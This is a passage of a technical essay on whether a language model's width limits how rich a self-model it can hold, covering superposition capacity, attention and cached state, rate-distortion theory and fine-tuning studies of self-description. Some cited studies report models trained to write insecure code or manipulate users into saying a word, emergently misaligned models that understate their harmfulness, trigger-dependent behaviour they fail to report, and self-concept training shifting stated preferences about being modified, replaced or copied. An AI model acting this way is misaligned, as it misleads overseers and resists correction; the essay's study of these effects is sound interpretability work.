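L = a/τ^(1/3) + b/d + c/ℓ + L₀,

where τ measures training time, ℓ is the number of layers, L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and a, b and c are constants to be fitted. According to this formula, when compute is divided in the best possible way, limited width accounts for a third of the avoidable loss. For the Pythia models, however, the fit had to determine b, c and L₀ from only six models, and Liu and Gore themselves call the evidence on width and depth less conclusive than that on training time. The Chinchilla data, which cover more widths and depths, agree with the formula better.

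Even a clean 1/d law would not prove that interference causes it. Liu and Gore describe a rival explanation as the mainstream view: language contains patterns whose frequencies follow a power law, models learn the common ones first, and the loss follows a power law as a result. On this explanation, a narrow model does worse because it has not learned the rarer patterns, and overlap need not contribute.

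Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) partially tested the formula above in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*. The formula implies that the best width and the best depth each grow as the cube root of the parameter count. Sun and colleagues trained small language models of 152 different shapes, with up to 50 million parameters, and found that the best depth grew faster than that, with an exponent of about 0.46, which leaves roughly 0.27 for width. Their models are tiny by current standards and the formula is meant for large ones, so the two results may still be compatible. But at these sizes, using extra parameters to add layers helped more than the formula predicts, which counts somewhat against the idea that width is the main bottleneck.

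## The case that superposition lifts the limit

People who think width is no serious obstacle can accept that d numbers hold a finite number of bits, as long as a self-model needs few of them at any moment. Concepts about the model itself would be a small addition to the many it already has. Much of the information about its state is already in the residual stream, where later layers can read it. Attention gives access to the streams at earlier positions, and a model that reasons in text can write down what doesn't fit elsewhere.

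### A small addition to a large vocabulary

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss formula guarantees Llama 2 7B only about eight nearly perpendicular directions. Guha estimates that the model has room for about 40 million. To get this estimate, Guha combines a measure of how much overlap the model tolerates with a new formula for how many directions fit at that tolerance.

To measure the tolerance ε, Guha computed the overlap between every pair of token vectors in a model's vocabulary. Most overlaps are close to zero, with a tail of larger ones between related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". Guha set ε two standard deviations above the average, roughly the point above which most pairs are related. This value was below 0.1 in 31 of 45 models. It was above 0.2 in the other 14, and the method gives no meaningful capacity for them. Nearly all of those 14 use the same matrix for input and output tokens.

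The new formula comes from an experiment. Guha took between 2,000 and 32,000 random vectors, in up to 4,096 dimensions, and had an optimiser push them apart to make the largest overlap as small as possible. The results closely followed

n = d·exp(dε²/C), with C about 1.29.

The older formula lacks the factor d in front, so it predicts some overlap even for the first d directions, which can be exactly perpendicular. On the optimised vectors, the new formula was off by 8% on average, while the old one, with its constant refitted, was off by about 975%.

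For individual models, Guha used a more flexible version with four fitted constants:

| Model | Width | Estimated ε | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.055 | 457,000 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 4,096 | 0.049 | 1.8 million |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 0.065 | 40 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8,192 | 0.044 | 44 million |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8,192 | 0.061 | 8.5 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.048 | 122 billion |

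In Llama 2 7B, the vocabulary uses about 64,000 of the 40 million directions, because each of the 32,000 tokens has one vector for input and another for output. Ten thousand concepts about the model itself would take up one in every 4,000 directions.

These capacity estimates are very rough. For Llama 2 7B, the formula with a single constant gives about 2 billion directions, about fifty times as many as the flexible version, although both fit the experimental data well. Both figures extrapolate a long way from 32,000 vectors. They are also extremely sensitive to ε. At width 8,192, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the capacity by more than 800,000. The formula treats ε as the largest overlap between any two directions, but Guha's estimate of ε is a threshold that some token pairs exceed by construction. Guha adds that features may not tolerate the same overlap as token vectors. But the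 argument doesn't depend on a precise figure. Even if the true capacity of Llama 2 7B were a hundredth of the lower estimate, ten thousand self-concepts would use only 2.5% of it.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, seemed to confirm the superposition account. They trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet. These networks learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million were ever active. The published examples included features that became active when someone asked the model about itself, and some of these represented artificial intelligence in general.

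Later work casts doubt on treating these numbers as a count of the model's features. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers choose the size of a dictionary, and that its entries can overlap or split one feature into several. They cite a comparison on a small four-layer language model. With one family of methods, the number of active entries grew with the size of the dictionary. A method that splits up the weights instead of the activations found between 6,500 and 7,000 active components, even when the researchers varied the number available by a factor of eight. So the 12 million may partly reflect the size of the dictionary. Also, a feature that responds to questions about AI may represent only that topic, rather than track anything happening inside the model.

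Even a reliable count of directions would give only n, not the number of values that later layers can recover at once. Guha describes capacity as a limit on what is geometrically possible, which a model may never reach. The size of the vocabulary is therefore a good answer to the objection that a model lacks room for self-concepts, but not to the objection that it has to use thousands of them at once.

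### Reading instead of copying

A model can keep a running account of its own state without storing a second description in the residual stream. If a feature for Paris is active because the model is likely to answer "Paris", a later layer can detect this by taking the inner product of the stream with the Paris direction. This uses no additional dimensions because the information is already in the stream.

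This works because information stays in the stream until a layer removes it. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which sparse dictionaries fitted separately to each layer produced a chain of seven features, and a method that covered all the layers together replaced the chain with a single feature from the first layer. Each linear readout needs one weight per dimension of the stream, so ten thousand readouts at width 4,096 need about 41 million weights, less than 1% of a 7-billion-parameter model.

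Some research on how models detect changes to their own activations fits this description. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that can sometimes detect when researchers have added a concept's direction to the stream. In the circuit that Macar and colleagues traced in Gemma 3 27B, as summarised in *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), early features that carry evidence of the addition suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". A model with such a circuit can report a change without building a second copy of the concept.

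But reading a feature is not the same as recognising it as one's own state. Suppose that a prompt mentions Rome while the model is leaning towards Paris. Both features are active, and a later layer can read both. We could try to mark the model's own inclination with a further feature for "this is my state", which gives

h = w_Rome + w_Paris + w_own + …

The sum is the same whichever city the marker is meant for, so the network needs something besides addition to bind the marker to the right content.

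A network could solve this with a direction for each combination, such as "Paris, as my likely answer". There would be plenty of directions if Guha's figures are even roughly right. But some layer has to compute the combination, which may need more width than storing it. The combined feature is then active in addition to the original one.

Models already seem to represent one important kind of internal state, their prediction of the next token, separately from the current token. Guha found that in several models with separate input and output matrices, a token's input and output vectors were largely perpendicular, so "the current token is Paris" and "the next token will probably be Paris" have different directions. A layer that reads the output direction therefore gets information about what the model is disposed to say, whatever the text contains. This self-model is very limited, but it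 takes no extra capacity because the model needs those directions to produce any output.

It is less clear that models make this distinction for other states. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not test whether their model could tell a change to its activations from a corresponding change to the text. Until a model passes such a test, its report that a concept is active may be about the concept rather than about the model. Reuse greatly reduces the information a self-model has to add, but binding still takes capacity, and it takes more as the model tracks more states at once.

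### Many positions and many layers

The width d limits only the vector at one position and one layer, and attention can read from earlier positions. In a 2025 post on X titled *How information flows through transformers*, a writer who uses the name janus used this to argue that transformers can, in principle, introspect on their earlier states. *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, from vgel.me, helped the argument reach researchers by including a summary of it in an experiment.

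janus describes two routes for information. One is the residual stream, which runs upwards through the layers at each position. The other runs sideways, from earlier positions to later ones. At every layer, the model computes a key and a value from the stream at each position. A later position computes a query, compares it with the earlier keys, and adds a weighted average of the corresponding values to its own stream. The model stores the keys and values of past tokens in what engineers call the K/V cache, so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

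The cache is much larger than the stream. In the earlier example of a 50-layer model of width 4,096, each token would add up to 2 × 50 × 4,096 = 409,600 numbers to the cache, a hundred times the width. (Many newer models store fewer to save memory.) After a thousand tokens, the cache would hold up to about 410 million numbers derived from the model's past internal states. These numbers are far from independent, since the stream changes only gradually from layer to layer, but a self-model spread over them would have much more room than in a single vector.

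Information can also take many different paths through this grid. To get from one point to another that is n layers higher and m positions later, it has to move up n times and right by a total of m positions, and it can mix the two in any order. The number of paths is

C(m + n, n) = (m + n)! / (m! n!)

Here n counts layers, not features. There are three paths for one layer and two positions, and about 10⁸⁶ for 50 layers and 1,000 positions, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. At any point, janus argues, the model receives its past states through a vast number of different transformations, so the architecture does not rule out introspection on them.

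The conclusion is right about the architecture, but the number of paths is a poor measure of how much information gets through, because all of the paths end in the same vector of d numbers. The value that a layer reads from an earlier position is itself a projection of a d-dimensional stream, and attention returns an average of such values. janus acknowledges that the size of the residual stream is the bottleneck on both routes. The argument does establish a difference between storage and access. The whole account doesn't have to fit into one vector as long as the part in use does, and attention can fetch different parts at different layers and positions.

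The model is also limited in which parts it can fetch. In *information flow in transformers*, the blogger nostalgebraist explains that each layer can read only what the same layer wrote at earlier positions. If the model computes a result 80% of the way through its layers, later tokens can use it only in the remaining 20%. Early layers can't read the finished results of earlier tokens, even though these are in memory, and have access only to information that has barely been processed.

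The reason is parallel training. Because no layer depends on higher layers at earlier positions, a computer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, one layer at a time. As a result, a self-model can access the most developed information about an earlier state only in the late layers. The model could still use that information to adjust an answer, but probably not as the starting point for long reflection within a single pass.

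Experiments confirm that the sideways route carries some information about past states. An experiment described on vgel.me first tested this with two concepts on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues extended the test to nine. They added a concept's direction to layers 21 to 42 while the model processed a first exchange. Then they removed it and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought in its previous message. The text was the same with or without the injection, so only the cached keys and values could carry information about it.

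With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to only 0.3%. When the prompt also contained a summary of janus's argument and the abstract of an earlier paper on introspection, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%. Answers to clear-cut factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also had the model pick the injected concept from a list of nine. With the most favourable prompt, the model's late layers carried 1.66 of a possible 3.17 bits of information about which concept had been injected.

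This demonstrates the route, but with only one or two bits of information. A stream of width 4,096 can hold 65,536 bits, so we can infer almost nothing from the result about how rich a self-model the cache could support. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also allow that the injected representation may have persisted without one process monitoring another. The effect of the document shouldn't count as evidence that janus is right either, because the same document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38% in Llama 3.3 70B.

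Theory doesn't settle how much the extra positions and layers add. The bounds on how many features a decoder can recover apply to one representation of a given width. Shi and colleagues looked for a published capacity bound that treats several layers jointly and found none. The theorems therefore don't justify applying the single-vector limit to the whole network, or concluding from the size of the cache that there is no limit.

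### Writing it down

A model can get around nostalgebraist's restriction by writing text. Each token it produces becomes part of the input, so the first layer can use it at the next position. A model that writes "this estimate is less certain than the other one" can return to that remark two thousand tokens later and process it with all its layers. In this way, a model could write out a self-model too large for one vector as a series of notes.

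One token from a vocabulary of 32,000 conveys at most 15 bits, so a model would need about 4,400 tokens to write down as many bits as a stream of width 4,096 can hold. But a useful description rarely needs all those bits, and the text can grow longer while the width stays fixed.

Written tokens may help even when they are meaningless, because each one adds a position with its own keys and values. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer suggestive evidence. When they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model was right 68% of the time with no added text and 84% of the time with meaningless filler. However, they also injected the concept over the filler, which gave the model more altered positions to read from. Filler made little difference when they asked directly about injected thoughts.

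Notes contain only what the model managed to put into words, as Zhang and colleagues' objection implies. The Qwen experiment suggests how much they can leave out. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the model's output matrix to the stream at intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see how probable each answer was at that point. Under injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layer 60. It then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers, and with the plain question the model denied that anything had happened. Information about which concept had been injected also declined near the end.

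The logit lens can mislead, and vgel.me reports a weaker rise towards "yes" in those layers even without an injection. Still, the output revealed much less than the stream contained. Written reasoning works as extra storage only if the model can and will write down the relevant state, and here it mostly didn't.

Width probably doesn't explain that loss, because the last layers of the model are as wide as layer 60. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that training may have discouraged claims of introspection, or that such claims are improbable as text, but they tested neither idea. They also cite a result from Macar and colleagues that points towards training. Removing directions associated with refusal from Gemma 3 27B raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. At least in these models, the stream seems to have had room for much of the information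 missing from the written account, and the model seems to have learned not to report it.

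## The case that a useful self-model can be small

On a third view, how much a self-model should hold depends on what the system uses it for, whereas the bandwidth argument and the reply from superposition both assume it should hold as much as possible. A system may need to predict, control or report its own behavior, and each of these tasks requires only certain facts. *On the Origins of Self-Modeling* (Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studied robots that learn to predict their own movements so that they can plan without physically trying everything out. The advantage of self-modeling over learning a task directly grew with the number of independent ways the robot could move (R² = 0.90). Such a self-model describes how a body moves and can ignore almost everything that happens in the computer controlling it.

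### Bits and tolerated error

Rate-distortion theory, which goes back to Claude Shannon, makes this more precise. Let X be the quantity a system wants to keep track of, X̂ the version it stores, and D the average error it can tolerate. The number of bits it needs is

R(D) = min I(X; X̂),

where I is the information, in bits, that the stored version carries about the true one. The minimum covers every way of storing X whose average error is at most D. A standard result, which *On Perceptual Lossy Compression* (2021) restates, is that R(D) never rises as D grows.

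Suppose a language model keeps an estimate of the probability that its answer is right. It can divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal steps and store only the number of the step that contains the estimate. If it reads each step as its midpoint, this rounding changes the estimate by at most half a step.

| Largest error | Steps | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1/128 (under 1 percentage point) | 64 | 6 |
| 1/16 (about 6 points) | 8 | 3 |
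| 1/4 (25 points) | 2 | 1 |

The table uses the largest error instead of the average, which simplifies the arithmetic. Every doubling of the tolerated error saves one bit.

The definition of an error can matter more than the error's size. If the model uses the estimate only to decide whether to add a warning, and should add one when the estimate is below 50%, then one bit recording whether it is below 50% gives the right decision every time. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) surveys research that applies this kind of reasoning to people and machines with limited capacity. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023), the agent's designer chooses a number for the tolerated error. Nobody chooses that number for a language model's self-model, so training has to determine it indirectly,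 by rewarding some uses of self-knowledge and not others.

Storing a thousand quantities at three bits each takes 3,000 bits, less than 5% of what a stream of width 4,096 can carry at 16 bits per number. The stream therefore has enough raw capacity for them, though later layers might not be able to read all thousand at once.

### Networks that become easier to model

The number of bits also depends on the system the self-model describes. For a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation σ and mean squared error D, the formula gives ½·log₂(σ²/D). Halving the standard deviation of a network's activations would therefore save one bit per activation at the same D.

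Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tested whether networks simplify themselves in some such way. They trained classifiers to predict the activations of their own hidden layers as well as the correct label. The training loss was

L = w_c·L_c + (w_s/m)·‖â − a‖²

where L_c is the ordinary classification loss, a is the list of m target activations, â is the network's prediction of them, and w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks. The network produces both â and a. Training can therefore reduce the second term either by improving the prediction or by changing the activations so that they are easier to predict.

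The group used three datasets. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the networks had one hidden layer of 64 to 512 neurons. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, the group added a hidden layer to ResNet-18, a standard image network. For IMDB film reviews, a simple text network with 128 hidden neurons judged whether each review was positive or negative. The group trained each variant ten times and removed its self-prediction outputs before comparing it with a network trained only on the main task.

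One measure of complexity was the standard deviation of the weights in the final layer, since a narrower spread means more weights are close to zero and contribute little. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), an estimate of how many parameters a solution effectively uses. It is low when many small changes to the weights leave the loss nearly the same.

Both measures fell on all three datasets. The RLCT generally fell further as self-prediction counted for more in training, and so did the spread of the weights, except on CIFAR-10. The paper graphs these reductions but gives no percentages, so its main evidence is their consistency. Accuracy hardly changed on the image tasks and rose slightly on the film reviews.

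The one exception was digit networks with 64 or 128 hidden neurons and a self-prediction weight of 20 or 50, which failed to learn their main task properly. Wider networks learned it at the same self-prediction weights. The bandwidth argument predicts this result, but the self-prediction task required the networks to predict every hidden neuron, whereas a selective self-model would predict only some of them.

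Premakumar and colleagues conclude that a network learns to predict itself partly by making itself simpler. A commenter on their forum post, *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, suggested that the network could instead always guess zero and shrink its activations until the guess was nearly right. The self-prediction task would then only penalize large activations, and the network would have no self-model. The group replied that its training signal depends on how the activations vary together, and promised a direct comparison with such a penalty. The narrower spread of the final weights is weak evidence against pure shrinkage, because a network with smaller activations would need larger final weights to give equally confident answers.

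When the target layer feeds directly into the output layer, the network can predict that layer perfectly by copying it. The group found that the weights moved towards copying without reaching it, and attributed this to local optima. But the gradient they derive for those weights is zero only when the predictions are perfect, so slow training seems a likelier cause. A near-copy isn't a compact self-model, so the experiment shows at most that self-prediction can simplify the network being modelled.

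The networks were small and the tasks easy, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a language model. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) comes close. During training, a small added module predicts the language model's next final-layer state from the current state and the next token, which encourages the model to compress what it has read. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026), a network predicts how changes to its internal structure will affect its behavior. Both differ too much from the original task to count as replications.

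### Describing a learned behaviour

Better evidence about language models comes from *Tell Me About Yourself*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to choose consistently between a risky and a safe option, using training examples that never labelled either option as risky (Wang, Engels and colleagues, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, 2025). When the researchers later asked a model about its predisposition in choosing between lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking" (quoted in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026), though nobody had trained it to describe itself. Other models could describe their tendency to write insecure code, or their aim of making a conversation partner say a particular word.

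A disposition like this takes few bits to describe. "Risky" or "safe" takes one bit, and a rating from 0 to 100 takes less than seven. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) summarises a model's risk attitude in two numbers, one for how strongly it responds to rising danger and one for its general bias. If the model already has a direction for risk-taking, identifying it among the 40 million directions that Guha estimates for Llama 2 7B takes about 25 bits.

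Fine-tuning seems to do something almost this simple. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The correction added vectors to the activations that lay along almost the same line for a training question and for an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. When a single constant vector replaced the correction, the model still described its own attitude to risk correctly. When the model had been trained to make safe choices, the words closest to the vector included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

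Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of Betley's experiments with a correction of rank 1 in a single layer. Everything such a correction adds is a multiple of one fixed vector. They also tried a directly trained constant vector. The table gives the share of answers that they classified as self-aware:

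| Learned behaviour | Rank 32, all layers | Rank 1, one layer | One constant vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Making the user say "ring" | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Making the user say "spring" | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The directions for risk and for insecure code overlapped by between −0.27 and 0.19. Some of these overlaps are well above chance at such widths, but removing the shared part barely changed the self-descriptions. There was no general direction for self-awareness, so a self-model of this kind needs a separate entry for each disposition.

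It is debatable how much of a self-model this is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats the constant-vector result as evidence of a partly introspective mechanism. But a vector that pushes a model towards the concept of risk could make it choose gambles and also say "risk" when asked about its habits, without the answer depending on the choices. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) suggests that a learned association can be enough for a model to predict its own output. After being fine-tuned to begin its answers with arbitrary labels, Qwen3-8B could predict which label it would use.

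### Five numbers for each character

Arbitrary preferences are a harder test, because a general concept such as risk can't supply the answer. Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025) found in *Self-Interpretability* that models could report the numerical weights they had learned to give different attributes when making decisions. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) extended this to the Qwen3 family in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained each model to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character's preferences were determined by five whole numbers between −100 and 100, which take at most 39 bits to store.

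The 32-billion-parameter model learned to act on these preferences well before it learned to report them. At an early checkpoint, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its self-reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models also learned to make the choices, but not to report the preferences behind them.

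The 14-billion-parameter model became much better at reporting its preferences when Atkinson and colleagues trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest that the preferences have to be in early enough layers for the model's existing mechanisms to put them into words. The model's width was the same throughout, which is strong evidence that width didn't cause the earlier failure.

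Results are similar for behaviour that depends on a trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a certain cue was present. A constant vector was enough to produce nearly perfect behaviour, but the model did not reliably report the trigger with either the vector or the full LoRA correction. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also notes that self-awareness from fine-tuning weakens when a behaviour depends on a trigger. A disposition can be small enough to fit in the network and still be inaccessible to the process that produces self-reports.

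### When reports and behaviour come apart

Self-reports can also follow much broader changes. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, which made them harmful in other areas too. Across 15 model versions, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. But retraining the trivia models on correct answers lowered average self-rated harmfulness from 0.62 to 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale, and measured harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, because the measured score uses the worst of ten answers. Still, the self-ratings seem to overstate the recovery, especially for the smaller versions.

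Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, give a more direct reason to doubt that one direction controls both what a model does and what it reports. They added directions to the activations of four open models and measured the effect on risk questionnaires and two gambling games. Directions from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons and behaviour in none. Directions from the models' own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 comparisons but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Directions from explicit task instructions changed both, but only 32% of their effect on behaviour remained after they removed cues such as a preference for large quantities. When they combined two directions with opposite signs, reported and actual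 risk-taking changed in opposite ways in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model.

This need not contradict the constant-vector results. Wang and Bozoukov trained their vectors on the behaviour, whereas Kocielnik and colleagues mostly took theirs from differences in the models' existing activations. They suggest that fine-tuning can strengthen an initially weak link.

Using two directions instead of one adds almost nothing to the size of a self-model. A bigger problem is that a direction from one gambling game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. If "risk-taking" is a collection of narrow habits, an accurate self-model needs an entry for each, and a single number for risk will often be wrong.

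### Useful but not rich

A model that knows it likes gambles has little more than a label, so a critic of the third position could accept all this and still object that the bandwidth argument concerns rich self-models. Any single answer may need only a label, but a model can store many labels in its weights and retrieve the few that a question calls for, as with the 100 characters. Even if a model can report only a small share of its activity, that may be enough.

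Small self-models can also have large effects. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning a model on statements about what it is, with no preferences or goals in them, changed the preferences it stated about being modified, replaced or copied.

The reply works better for stable facts about a model than for a running account of what it is doing. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that the accurate reports in Plunkett's experiments may come from stored self-knowledge and not from monitoring the decision as it happens. Plunkett's group also acknowledges this possibility. A warning about a doubtful answer needs one bit, but the model has to compute that bit for each answer. None of the fine-tuning experiments measures how many such bits a useful running account would need.

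### Plausible inventions

A compressed self-model may also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-off with Strong Realism Constraints* (2025) explains that JPEG images look blurry at low bit rates, but some newer methods synthesise the missing content. A compressed picture of a building may then have a convincing facade that differs in detail from the real one. Blau and Michaeli (2019), in *Rethinking Lossy Compression*, proved a three-way trade-off between bits, error and realism, so making reconstructions look more natural means using more bits, accepting more error, or both.

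A model with no information about how confident it is on a particular question minimises its expected squared error by always reporting its average confidence, which gives an error equal to the variance, σ². If it instead picks a figure at random from its usual distribution, its reports look as varied as real ones, but the expected error is 2σ². Language models learn to produce plausible text, so one would expect some pressure towards random reports. People similarly invent explanations for their own behaviour, and Singh and colleagues cite psychological research from the 1970s onwards on how often this happens.

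According to *On Perceptual Lossy Compression*, requiring perfect realism at most doubles the squared error at a given number of bits. But that limit applies to the best possible code, and a trained network may do much worse. Filling gaps can also produce correct answers. Before any training on preferences, all but the smallest of Atkinson's models described their choices better than chance, probably because the same common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions.

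Invented self-reports may leave traces inside the network. In 32 pairs of models, Atkinson and colleagues compared the parts of a small LoRA correction that mattered for making choices with the parts that mattered for reporting preferences. The average similarity was 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not. The two groups overlapped too much for the test to show whether any single model's reports were accurate or invented, and some accurate models with low similarity may have reached the right answer through an unrelated mechanism.

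Training can also improve a model's self-descriptions. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls untrained self-descriptions of learned behaviour unreliable and adds a trained module to improve them. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a further training stage, which teaches the module to prefer some reports over others, reduces invented reports. Such training works most directly for behaviours that researchers implanted themselves, because they know what a correct report should contain.

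## How many features can be active at once and still be read

Even a small self-model is useful only if later layers can read it while the residual stream carries everything else the model needs. The number of features that can be active at once, k, grows far more slowly with the width d than the number of available features, n. The limit on k depends on how later layers read the features and on whether they must read every combination of active features correctly or only most combinations.

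### Cross-talk

The earlier formula for a linear readout used the feature's own direction wᵢ as the weights. A later layer can use any vector of weights bᵢ instead, which gives

bᵢ·h = fᵢ(bᵢ·wᵢ) + Σ fⱼ(bᵢ·wⱼ), summed over all j other than i.

The layer can scale bᵢ so that bᵢ·wᵢ = 1. The remaining sum is the interference, often called cross-talk. We assume from here on that strengths lie between −1 and 1, and we call an input k-sparse if at most k of its features are active.

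If no overlap bᵢ·wⱼ is larger than μ in size, the cross-talk can still reach kμ, when k contributions of the largest size all have the same sign. Usually they cancel to a large extent. With bᵢ = wᵢ and random directions, each overlap is typically about 1/√d. Independent contributions with mean zero add in squares, which makes the typical cross-talk

√(Σfⱼ²/d), or √(k/d) if k features all have strength 1.

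Worst-case interference therefore grows in proportion to k, while typical interference grows only as √k. Weak features also interfere little, since a feature at strength 0.3 adds 9% as much to the sum under the root as one at full strength, but they are correspondingly harder to read.

### Linear readouts that must always work

The strictest requirement is a single set of directions and linear readouts that recovers all n features, to within an error ε, for every k-sparse input. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, determined almost exactly how much width this takes. For a fixed ε, a width of order

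k² ln n

is enough, and a width of order at least

(k²/ln k)·ln(n/k)

is necessary. Here too n appears only inside a logarithm, but doubling the number of active features takes roughly four times the width.

The proof that k² ln n dimensions are enough uses random directions. Set each of a direction's d coordinates to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip, and read the feature with the same vector. The overlap between two such directions is an average of d random signs, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, gives

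P(|wᵢ·wⱼ| > μ) ≤ 2·exp(−dμ²/2).

There are fewer than n²/2 pairs of features, so the probability that any pair overlaps by more than μ is below n²·exp(−dμ²/2). This is less than 1 once d exceeds 4 ln(n)/μ², and some choice of signs must then keep every overlap within μ. The cross-talk from k active features is at most kμ, so μ = ε/k keeps it within ε, and the condition becomes

d > 4k² ln(n)/ε².

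The square appears because every overlap has to be k times smaller, and making random overlaps k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions.

The lower bound is harder because it must cover every possible choice of directions and readouts. The numbers bᵢ·wⱼ form an n × n matrix whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 for each feature to register in its own readout. The matrix has rank at most d, because each entry is an inner product of two vectors with d coordinates. But by a theorem Alon published in 2003, a matrix with ones on the diagonal and very small entries elsewhere has high rank. If d is too small, every group of n/(4k + 1) features must contain a pair with an overlap above ε/k.

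Garg and colleagues then draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between every two features that overlap this much. Turán's theorem gives the minimum number of lines when every group of that size contains at least one. This minimum is high enough that some readout must overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign. If k of those features are active at full strength and no others are, their cross-talk exceeds k·(ε/k) = ε even though the readout's own feature is absent, so the design fails on that input.

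The proof limits the overlap between a readout and the directions of other features, but it does not require the feature directions themselves to be nearly perpendicular. Garg and colleagues construct a code in which all the feature directions point almost the same way and each readout is almost perpendicular to its own feature's direction, yet every readout works. They add one large shared vector to all the directions and a different one to all the readouts. These two vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to everything else, so they contribute almost nothing to the inner products between readouts and directions. Such codes are impossible if all the vectors have a length close to 1. Still, estimates of how many features a network could read with separately chosen weights can be too low if they are based on overlaps between feature directions, such as those Guha measured between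 token vectors.

### What one activation function adds

The k² limit also applies to a neuron that adds a bias to its weighted sum and passes the result through an activation function such as a ReLU, at least when the task is to detect whether a feature is present. Suppose features are either absent or present at strength 1, and a neuron's output must be positive exactly when its feature is present. If the activation function never decreases, a higher output means a higher weighted sum, so some threshold on the weighted sum must already separate the inputs with the feature from those without it. Garg and colleagues prove that detectors of this kind also need a width of order (k²/ln k)·ln(n/k).

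This is consistent with the earlier example with two features in one number, where a ReLU raised R² from 1/2 to 0.99. In that example, h = f₁ − f₂. As long as at most one feature is active, h is 1 if f₁ is present and 0 or −1 if it is absent, so a threshold at 1/2 on h already detects f₁ perfectly. When f₁ is absent, the ReLU improves the estimate by turning −1 into 0, which reduces the average error but does not enlarge the set of inputs on which detection works.

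Cleaning up in this way matters more over many layers. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reviews constructions that apply thresholds or correct errors after each stage, so that small amounts of cross-talk do not accumulate. Several layers together could also decode in a more elaborate way, which the theorem does not cover. Garg and colleagues leave two-layer decoders as an open problem.

### Typical inputs

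The k² limit comes from inputs on which many active features interfere with the same readout in the same direction. These inputs are a tiny share of all possible combinations of active features. *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) analyses the case where the set of active features is independent of how the features interfere.

Vompa fixes any set of k active features and draws all n directions at random from the unit sphere. For a single readout, the probability that the cross-talk reaches ε is at most 2·exp(−dε²/(2k)). Multiplying by n gives a bound on the probability that any readout fails. If the signal contains no other noise, this probability is at most δ as long as

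d ≥ (2k/ε²)·ln(2n/δ).

The required width now grows in proportion to k instead of k². Vompa checked how tight the formula is by running 40,000 trials for each of many small settings, with up to 4,096 features, 512 dimensions and 24 active features. A refined estimate that treats the cross-talk as normally distributed came close to the observed failure rates when failures were rare.

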